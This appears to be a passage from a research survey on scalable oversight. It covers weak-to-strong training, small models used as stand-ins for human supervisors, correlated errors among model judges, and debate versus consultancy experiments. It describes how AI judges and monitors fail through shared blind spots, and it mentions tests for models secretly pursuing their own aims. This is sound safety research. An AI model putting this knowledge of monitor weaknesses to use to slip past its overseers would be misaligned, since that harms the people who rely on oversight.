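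Burns and colleagues name a second difference between their experiment and the real problem. Their strong models' pretraining data probably included human discussions of similar questions, whereas a superhuman model's will not include superhuman answers. They tested this by training DINO models, vision networks pretrained on images without labels, on AlexNet's labels for ImageNet photographs. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the better student 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. So a student can outperform its supervisor even when its pretraining data included no human answers to the task. AlexNet's errors are not much like people's, though, so the result is only weak evidence about human labels.

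### Experiments with human labels

Nobody appears to have published the check that Burns and colleagues proposed, which would use third-graders (about eight or nine years old) as supervisors. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) used some third-grade-level training questions, but the labels were not children's answers. It found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions.

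That result would be reassuring if human supervisors labelled easy questions well and could leave out the hard ones. Burns and colleagues got a less favourable result with chess puzzles rated by how hard people find them. Models trained only on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but not on the hardest.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) makes the most direct comparison between human and small-model labels. Tao and Li used Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two answers. They trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on part of this data and had it label the rest. The student models had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. Tao and Li trained each student twice on the same pairs of answers, once with OPT-125M's labels and once with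 the human labels.

The small model, OPT-125M, agreed with the crowd workers on only 60.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the students it trained were about as good as those trained on human labels, and often slightly better, according to a separate model that scored their answers. GPT-4 compared the two versions of five students on 100 prompts, and each version won about half the time. The results were similar for a summarization task. Replacing OPT-125M with a supervisor of 1.3 or 8 billion parameters made little difference.

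At first sight, this is strong support for using small models in place of people. But another of Tao and Li's experiments suggests that their test could hardly have detected a difference. They trained OPT-1.3B on different subsets of the small model's labels:

| Labels used | Agreement with people | Improvement over the untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6% | 2.61 |
| Only those that matched people's choices | 100% | 2.56 |
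| Only those that contradicted people's choices | 0% | 1.79 |

Labels that always contradicted the human choice still produced more than two thirds of the improvement. Tao and Li take this as a sign that the human labels are unreliable, and their scoring model did rate the small model's choice higher in 44% of the disagreements. The training design is probably another reason, because the student first learns to imitate the chosen answers, and even the answers that people rejected are often reasonable. If the choice of answer matters so little, quite different supervisors will produce similar students.

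The small model had also learned its preferences from the crowd workers, so it may have inherited some of their systematic errors. The people in this experiment could understand the conversations better than the students could, so they were not weak supervisors. The study therefore compares two sources of labels for an ordinary task, and doesn't show what happens when people supervise a model that outperforms them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) nevertheless builds on the study's finding that small models can match human annotators.

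*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a task on which the model does outperform its human supervisors. The task is to tell which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the man wrote. Five people were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a model given correct examples was right on 80%. The people also labelled 48 pairs as examples for the model's prompt, but the model did not reach its full ability with those examples.

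The weak supervision in this experiment came from real humans, and it worked poorly. Their labels on the 48 examples were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than chance, so the failure could be due to low accuracy alone and not to any human pattern in the mistakes. A small model that labelled the same pairs equally badly would have helped to separate these two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

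In the same study, the researchers also trained a model without a supervisor. They had the model search for the set of labels it found most consistent with one another, then used those labels as training data. This worked as well as training on correct labels for the blog posts, and better than training on crowd workers' labels for a set of chatbot answers. When a model can work out the task this way, the errors of a human or small-model supervisor hardly matter.

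The method did no better than chance on a task that the researchers designed to defeat it, in which the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not predict such an arbitrary preference. When a model cannot predict what people want, it has to rely on their labels, and mistakes in those labels can do the most harm.

Small models can play chess better than the people whose games they learned from, despite those people's mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters only on the moves of online games between people. One model saw only players rated up to 1000, and another only players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500. The models were trained from scratch, so they had no prior knowledge of chess.

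The models outperformed their teachers only when they always played the move to which they gave the highest probability, not when they picked moves at random in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose half of the weak players find the best move in a position and the rest are split among ten bad ones. A model that imitates this mixture is right half the time, but a model that always plays the most common move is in effect taking a majority vote, and is right every time.

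A vote doesn't correct a mistake that most players make, because the model will then make it every time. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data. Their work shows that weak players can train a stronger one when their mistakes are scattered. Burns and colleagues' artificial labels also did best when the errors were scattered.

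None of these experiments gives people and a small model the same hard questions, matches their accuracy, and compares strong models trained on each set of answers. Such a study would be modest by current standards. The people could be adults, as long as the questions are too hard for them and have known answers.

### When only the gap in ability matters

The best argument for using a small model as the supervisor is that some questions depend only on the difference in ability between supervisor and student. One is whether a student can outperform its supervisor at all. Students have done so with supervisors as different as small language models, AlexNet and amateur chess players, so the answer probably doesn't depend on the supervisor making human mistakes. Another is whether a method gets worse as the gap widens. To study that, researchers have to vary the gap, which is easy with a series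 of models but would be very hard with people, who would have to be recruited at finely graded levels of ability.

However, how much of the gap a student recovers depends on the kind of mistakes its supervisor makes, because the artificial labels changed PGR drastically without changing the supervisor's accuracy. The ranking of training methods may too. The confidence loss lets the student overrule its supervisor, which helps when the student's answer is better. But with a preference like the one for poems about the sun, it could lead the student to overrule a correct supervisor.

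If Burns and colleagues are right that human mistakes are easier to copy, failures with small supervisors are more informative than successes. A method that can't stop a student from copying a small model's errors is unlikely to stop it from copying human ones. The PGR of about 0.1 on reward modelling is therefore stronger evidence that a method will fail with human supervisors than the 0.8 on language questions is that it will succeed. The chess results suggest an exception when the supervisors are a large and varied group of people, whose mistakes may cancel out, while a single small model repeats its own.

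## Mistakes that models share with one another

A small model that checks a stronger one may make the same mistakes. If both models have the same wrong maximum dose for a drug, the small one will approve the stronger one's advice, while a nurse who knows the right dose would reject it. A kappa between the small model and people can't reveal this problem because it leaves out the stronger model, so researchers also need to compare the two models' mistakes.

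### A kappa for answer probabilities

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how similar models' mistakes are, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and it uses the probability a model gives to every option. For example, if one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and another gives A 49% and B 51%, the two hardly differ, but comparing only their top answers would count them as disagreeing.

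For multiple-choice questions, the calculation has five steps:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This is the chance that they would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its probabilities.
2. Average the result over all questions to get the observed agreement.
3. For each model, average the probability it gives to the correct option.
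4. Calculate how often two unrelated models with those averages would agree, if they spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. This is the expected agreement.
5. Put both figures into the formula for kappa.

If the averages in step 3 are p and q, and every question has m options, then:

expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (m − 1)

Suppose one model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%, and another gives them 50%, 40%, 5% and 5%. Step 1 gives 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.425.

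When researchers know only which answers the models chose, they give each chosen answer a probability of 1. In the first worked example of kappa, the two parties got 80 and 70 of 100 items right; both were right on 62 and both were wrong on 12. If each item had four options, expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.58, and CAPA would depend on how often the two parties chose the same wrong answer on those 12 items.

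| Same wrong answer | Observed agreement | CAPA | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 8 of 12 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

With only two options, any two wrong answers are the same, so CAPA equals kappa.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it has the drawback of rising with confidence as well as similarity. Suppose a model gives the correct option 70% and each of three wrong options 10% on every question. Its observed agreement with a copy of itself is 0.52, and so is the expected agreement, which makes CAPA 0. If the model instead put all its probability on one answer and was right 70% of the time, its CAPA with a copy would be 1. Goel and colleagues report that other measures of similarity showed the same trends as CAPA in their experiments, though less clearly.

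### Judges that accept their own mistakes

Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study language models as judges. Nine models with 7 to 72 billion parameters graded other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without an answer key. The 39 models being judged also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, so the researchers could calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge.

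AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for all nine judges. It was generally stronger for small judges.

| Judge family | Smaller judge: correlation | Larger judge: correlation |
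|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.60 | 72B: 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.65 | 70B: 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 0.65 | 27B: 0.65 |

The effect can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% of the time, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

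Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. But the result can arise without any such preference, because a model judging without an answer key has to work out the answer itself and will tend to accept an answer that matches its own, right or wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same bias in a test where style could not affect the marks. They used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking other models. The marks were too high for models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate models.

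An invented example shows why. The judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, and accepts an answer only if it matches its own.

| | Actually right | Right, and judge agrees | Wrong, and judge agrees | Accepted by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | 58 | 11 | 69 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 78 | 5 | 83 |

The stronger model's true lead is 30 points, but the judge's scores show a lead of only 14. A small overseer usually has to grade a model stronger than itself, so it will tend to give that model too low a score overall. The low score hides the fact that the judge still accepts five of the stronger model's ten wrong answers.

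### Supervisors that resemble their students

Similarity also matters when a small model labels a stronger model's training data. Goel and colleagues ran weak-to-strong training with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks Burns and colleagues had used. They measured each student's CAPA with its supervisor before training.

Student models improved more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisor models. This makes sense, because a supervisor that agrees with its student on everything can't teach it anything. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Similarity then accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

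These are the average accuracies over all 180 training runs:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels (the ceiling) | 86.3% |

The supervisors had already trained on correct labels for each task and were, on average, more accurate than the untrained students. Some of the students' improvement may therefore be ordinary learning from a more accurate supervisor.

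The study also compares the student with a ceiling model trained on correct labels, a comparison that the original agreement results lacked. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time and wrong 28.1% of the time. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge the student gained from the supervisor.

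Both figures reflect more than the supervisor's influence, because two copies of a model trained on slightly different data also disagree on some questions. Training a second ceiling model and comparing it with the first would show how many.

### How often two wrong models agree

Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale, using the answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

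When two models on Helm both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Agreement was higher than chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm. It was highest between a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

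A regression shows which pairs of models agree most. The baseline is a pair with average accuracy, different developers and, on Hugging Face, different base architectures. The table gives the difference in agreement from that baseline, in percentage points. "High" and "low" accuracy mean one standard deviation above and below average, and the last two rows combine the regression's separate accuracy terms.

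| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models high in accuracy | +5.0 | +13.5 |
| One high, one low | about −2 | about −3 |

A weak model and a strong one tend to share fewer wrong answers than two strong models do. This is a reason to use small models as overseers, provided they come from a different developer and have a different architecture from the model they oversee. Many experiments don't meet that condition. Burns and colleagues took all their language models from the GPT-4 family, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues had OLMo2-1B supervise OLMo2-13B.

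Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, particularly among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. More capable models may also be more confident, which by itself can raise CAPA, but the trend also appears in Kim and colleagues' measure, which doesn't use probabilities.

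Random choice is a low standard for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In the earlier exam example, the 40 students who answered wrongly split 24, 10 and 6 among the three wrong answers. Two of them picked at random would agree about 45% of the time, compared with a third if students chose among the wrong answers at random. A human benchmark would require people's answers to the same questions, and neither study compares models with people in this way.

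The trend with accuracy may also be partly due to the questions. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that more accurate models may choose the closer ones more often. An error in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two accurate models would both choose the true answer and be marked wrong.

### Several judges, the same errors

In *JEV vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared models' verdicts with human ones on material from nine sets of work that people had already marked. They tested Jev, a commercial classifier that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, against three low-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four judged the same material using the same rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking a piece of work.

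One set contained chatbot replies to health questions, with verdicts from physicians. One version of Jev made 92 errors on this set, and 55.8% of the language models' verdicts on those items repeated its error. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 27.5%. On the seven sets with graded scales, the language models repeated between 57.7% and 67.5% of Jev's errors, compared with an expected 26.9% to 54.0%. The overlap was greatest where Jev was most confident. On its 84 most confident errors in those seven sets, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong mark.

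Some of these "errors" may not be failures of judgement. In the sets with several human raters, the raters were unanimous on only 10 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. In another set, of essays by school pupils learning English, all the models gave lower marks than the trained raters did. Adding one level to each of Jev's marks raised its exact agreement with the human marks from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% agreement between two raters.

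The raters had probably learned what to expect of such pupils, while the models had only the written criteria. Untrained people given the same criteria might also have marked too low, but Rao and Callison-Burch did not test this. The health replies are better evidence that models share real mistakes. The researchers examined 12 confident errors in those replies, and the physicians were unanimous on 11 of them. The language models repeated all 12 errors in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10.

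Shared errors limit what researchers can gain by asking several models and taking a vote. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors:

effective number of judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that another panel of ten was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and finds that changing the model family or the prompt style does not eliminate the shared errors. The experiments with teams of programmers found that human panels are not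 fully independent either, so comparing models with people would require the same calculation for a human panel.

### Which way does the bias run?

When a small model oversees a strong one, blind spots that the two share can make oversight look worse or better than it would with human overseers, depending on whether the researchers have an answer key.

Suppose a strong model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. A person would catch 14 of the wrong answers, but a small model that shares many of the strong model's blind spots catches only 8. Neither rejects a right answer. Researchers with an answer key will report that the small model caught 40% of the errors, although a person would have caught 70%. Using the small model in place of a person therefore makes oversight look worse than it would be with people.

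Without an answer key, the researchers can count as errors only the answers that the overseer rejects. They will report that the strong model is 92% accurate, when a person's check would have given 86% and the true figure is 80%. The overseer shares the strong model's blind spots, so it misses errors that people would have caught. This second case is more dangerous because the results don't reveal the problem.

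In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, two language-model judges agreed with human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.81. But the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Each judge also rejected 25–29% of valid alternative answers, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had labelled simply correct.

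Using a small model in place of a person in an experiment can also make oversight look better than it would be with people, because people and strong models may share mistakes that the small model doesn't make. For example, a person who believes a myth will accept it from a strong model, but a small model that never learned the myth may not. The smallest GPT-3 apparently hadn't learned some myths.

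Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI systems will make "alien mistakes", which human reviewers may struggle to notice because people rarely make them. In their example, an AI research agent tests whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. They also expect AI systems' errors to be more correlated than people's, because the systems share training data, methods and sometimes parameters.

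The paper supports this argument with examples but doesn't measure how often such mistakes occur or how often reviewers miss them. The grid puzzles give some reason for doubt, because a classifier often could not tell newer models' errors from human ones. Even if Bowkis and colleagues are right, the effect on experiments with small models is uncertain, since a small model might overlook an alien mistake because it would make the same one, or might notice it more easily than a person would.

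They also argue that training an AI system to win human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. By the same reasoning, training against a small model leaves the errors that the small model misses. The two trained systems could therefore end up with different faults, even if people and the small model catch equally many errors at the start.

In weak-to-strong training, using people instead of a small model as the supervisor could have two opposing effects. Image classifiers resembled one another more than they resembled people, and so did the language models that Säuberli and colleagues tested on exam questions. If people also differ more from a strong student than a small supervisor does, Goel and colleagues' result suggests that the student would gain more from people. But Burns and colleagues suspect that a strong student would copy human mistakes more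 easily. Both could be true, because a student may make few human mistakes before training and still learn them quickly from human labels. No study here measures which effect is larger.

Researchers could find out how much this matters in a particular experiment by collecting some human answers to its questions. CAPA doesn't require probabilities, so they could use it to compare the strong model with each person and with the small model. If CAPA is much higher for the small model than for people with similar accuracy, the small model probably shares mistakes with the strong model that people would catch.

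## Human and model judges of the same debates

Debate experiments are the most direct test of whether replacing human judges with models changes a result, because several teams have run them with both. Researchers usually compare debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, with consultancy, in which one system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%.

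Carro and colleagues reported in October 2026 that debate helps people but mostly doesn't help weaker models. If they're right, researchers who test debate only on models might abandon a method that works for people.

### Debates about mirror life and supersonic aircraft

The debates covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. Each topic had a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of more specific ones. The false general statement about supersonic aircraft was that nobody has built a reliable one. A matching specific statement, also false, was that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and gave up because it wasn't viable. In fact, the United States banned such flights. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100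 words each.

The 507 human participants first said which general statement they believed, and about half chose the true one. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and in most conditions chose again between the same two statements. Each person saw only one topic.

The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the researchers also induced beliefs in them. They gave the model standing instructions to hold the true general belief in half the trials and the false one in the other half. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

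| Judge | Own beliefs | Induced beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41 → 58* | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 → 90* | 52 → 53 |
| GPT-4o | 86 → 85 | 54 → 61* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 → 91 | 50 → 60* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 → 96 | 53 → 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 → 79 | 52 → 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 → 63 | 53 → 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 → 59 | 63 → 44* |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72 → 48* | 44 → 40 |

Consultancy didn't help people. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

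### How large was the human gain?

The 92 people in the first row started at 41% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, so part of their 16-point gain may be a return to a more typical score. Another 232 people read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Fifty-eight people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched from right to wrong, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

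But a gain of 10 points is no larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain with induced beliefs. The contrast between people and models is therefore clear for Claude Sonnet 4 and the small models, but much less clear for some other models.

Human judges' final accuracy was 58% with debate and 49% with consultancy, but the groups of 92 and 80 people were too small to establish that humans judge more accurately with debate.

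### Small judges that favoured the first speaker

Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B are the only small models in the study. With their own beliefs, all three were less accurate after a debate than before it, though only Gemma's drop in accuracy was statistically significant.

Much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from the order of the arguments. The researchers showed each debate twice, once with the correct side first and once with it second. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma was right 68% and 27% of the time. A judge that always picked the first speaker would average 50%, regardless of its accuracy without the debate, so a strong bias towards the first speaker pulls an accurate model's score down towards 50%.

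The order even determined whether debate appeared to help. These are the results for small models that had been given the true general belief:

| Judge | Before the debate | Correct side first | Correct side second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 90% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 87% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77% | 95% | 29% |

Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise finds that stronger model judges have less position bias than weaker ones, but still have some. Showing the judge both orders and averaging the results keeps either side from gaining an advantage, but it doesn't restore the accuracy the judge loses to the bias. A researcher who used Gemma in place of people could conclude that debate harms judgement, when the experiment had mostly measured Gemma's bias toward whoever spoke first.

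When Qwen had been given the false general belief, its accuracy fell from 45% to 14% after a debate. It fell in both orders, so order alone doesn't explain the drop. Among people who held the false belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

### One person and two models in a panel

Carro and colleagues also put each of 105 people on a panel with two models, one given the true general belief and the other the false one. The people were not told that the other panel members were models. All three members read the debate, gave a verdict, discussed it and then gave a second verdict.

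| Panel member | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the true belief | 65% | 67% | 70% |
| Models with the true belief | 84% | 99% | 88% |
| People with the false belief | 33% | 40% | 42% |
| Models with the false belief | 22% | 33% | 24% |

The models lost most of what they had gained from the debate once they began to discuss it. People kept improving slightly, but none of their changes was statistically significant. Discussion with models therefore gave people no clear benefit, nor did discussion among people in a separate condition.

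Another difference was that people became more confident as they became more accurate, while the models' average confidence stayed between 84 and 89 even when they were mostly wrong. In the experiments with people alone, those who reported a confidence of at least 75 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. In model-only panels, models given a false belief were less confident when right than when wrong. An experiment on whether to trust a judge's confident verdicts could therefore reach opposite conclusions with people and with these models.

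### Other explanations for the difference

A model that starts at 85% accuracy can gain at most 15 points, while people who start at 48% can gain up to 52. Debate eliminated a net 37% of GPT-5.2's errors, compared with 20% of the errors made by the 324 people. High starting accuracy explains why strong models gained few points, but not why Claude Sonnet 4 and the small models lost accuracy.

Inducing false beliefs gives models more room to improve, but those beliefs may not work as human ones do. Before the debate, the models' specific answers matched their induced general belief 87% of the time, while people's matched their real belief 67% of the time. The models were also told to answer authentically from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may interpret these instructions as conflicting.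 After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. It may have been keeping to its assigned perspective more consistently rather than being persuaded.

Most of the "weaker" judges were also large commercial models, and some may have been too close to the debater in ability for debate to help. More importantly, the researchers tested only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with consultancy, so the study can't show whether small models rank debate and consultancy as people do.

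The study also doesn't compare errors item by item. The 324 people who answered the same question twice were spread over 100 pairs of statements, or about three people per pair. That is too few to tell which questions people found hard, and so whether models failed on the same ones.

### Debate beats consultancy for both kinds of judge

Two earlier studies also used both people and models as judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read, and software checked the debaters' quotations. The human judges were 21 people whom the researchers had trained and selected from a group of 30. The model judges were about as capable as the debaters.

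In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued the cases, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B also judged the claims.

The table compares these results with those of Carro and colleagues. It shows accuracy before or without help, and then after help. For Qwen2.5-7B, it shows only the final figures.

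| Task and judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden story: people | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Hidden story: models | 48 → 54 | 48 → 76 |
| COVID-19 claims: people | 61 → 60 | 63 → 70 |
| COVID-19 claims: Qwen2.5-7B | 52 | 71 |
| Science and technology: people | 51 → 49 | 41 → 58 |
| Science and technology: Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 → 77 | 85 → 79 |

Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy in every row, although the difference for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. A researcher would have ranked the two methods the same way using either human or model judges.

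However, debate's advantage over consultancy was roughly twice as large for models as for people in both studies. It was 10 points for people and 22 for models with the hidden story, and 10 points for people and 19 for Qwen2.5-7B on the COVID-19 claims. Replacing people with models would have made consultancy look nearly useless for the hidden story, although it raised people's accuracy by 18 points.

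Part of the reason may be that people were better at questioning a consultant or noticing a weak case, but they had trouble with this too. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts in which people had chosen wrongly and found that the most common problem in consultancy was the judge's failure to draw out the key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, in which human consultants often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. In debate, the most common cause of human error was a weak argument from the debater defending the right answer. People and models could therefore choose wrong answers for different reasons even where they rank the methods alike.

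The COVID-19 study and the study by Carro and colleagues don't conflict, although Qwen2.5-7B looks like a good judge in the first and a poor one in the second. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues compared a judge's answers before and after a debate. Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is so often wrong, so a judge can do much better with debate than with consultancy and still do worse than it would have done alone.

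### Did they make the same mistakes?

Rahman and colleagues also measured trial-level agreement, meaning how often people and models gave the same verdict on the same true-or-false claim.

After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, so they would agree on about 58% of the claims if their errors were independent. They agreed on 67.9%, which gives a kappa of about 0.24. Their errors were therefore only modestly similar, even though their accuracy was almost identical. Without a figure for how often two people agreed on a claim, it is unclear how close this is to agreement between humans.

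The researchers then gave GPT-4o a persona matching each participant's age, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and other details. After a debate, the personas raised the model's accuracy to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with people fell slightly, to 66.1%, and kappa fell to about 0.12.

For consultancy, the personas did increase GPT-4o's agreement with people, from 52% of claims, which is about chance, to 65%. Whether a persona makes a model a better stand-in for human judges can therefore depend on the oversight method, which complicates experiments that compare methods.

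### Debate compared with no help

The results for people and models match less reliably when debate is compared with judging unaided. People were more accurate after debate in all three studies. Models became much more accurate with the hidden story, but often did not improve in the study by Carro and colleagues.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. A model that can't see the story being debated lacks such facts, and so does a person who has never heard of mirror molecules, but a model that learned about mirror molecules in training already has them. If this is right, the difference in results comes partly from what the judges knew, and a model would be a better stand-in for a human judge if the researchers hid from it the facts that people don't have.

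The results of Kenton and colleagues, who used only model judges, fit this explanation. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, with judges ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its advantage over judging unaided was clear only where the debaters could see an article that the judge couldn't, and was small or absent on the other tasks. The researchers suspect that training also matters, because developers tune chat models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates.

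*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines which model judges benefit from debate when nothing is hidden from them. One model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

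Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Qwen3-4B, the smallest in the study, and GPT-OSS-20B gained nothing as judges. For both, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These two judges also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarized the critic's view as testimony.

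Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests testing whether a small model checks what debaters say before using it as a judge. If it doesn't, a failure of debate may be due more to the judge than to the method.

Carro and colleagues propose that debate works best when the judge is somewhat but not much weaker than the debaters. Human judges fit this idea poorly, because they probably knew less about the topics than any of the models did and still benefited. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative, since people and models differ in more than ability.

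### Human evaluators who trust the model

A person who knows that a model is usually right may accept its answer without much thought, which psychologists call automation bias. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how far such biases undermine simple forms of oversight.

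In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. GPT-3.5 had answered the questions on its own beforehand and got exactly three of each person's four right.

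The conversations raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%. But people would have scored 75% by accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly, so their attempts to catch its mistakes slightly lowered their accuracy overall.

People were somewhat critical of the model's answers. The log-odds they gave its answer rose about half as much when it was wrong as when it was right. People chose correctly in 72 conversations where the model's original answer was wrong, and in 40 of these they had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together useful information or both.

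Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones an overseer is there to catch. Those made up only a quarter of the questions, so the improvement had little effect on the overall score.

In a second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and checked them online. Some also received research advice from the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

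### A simpler explanation for an earlier success

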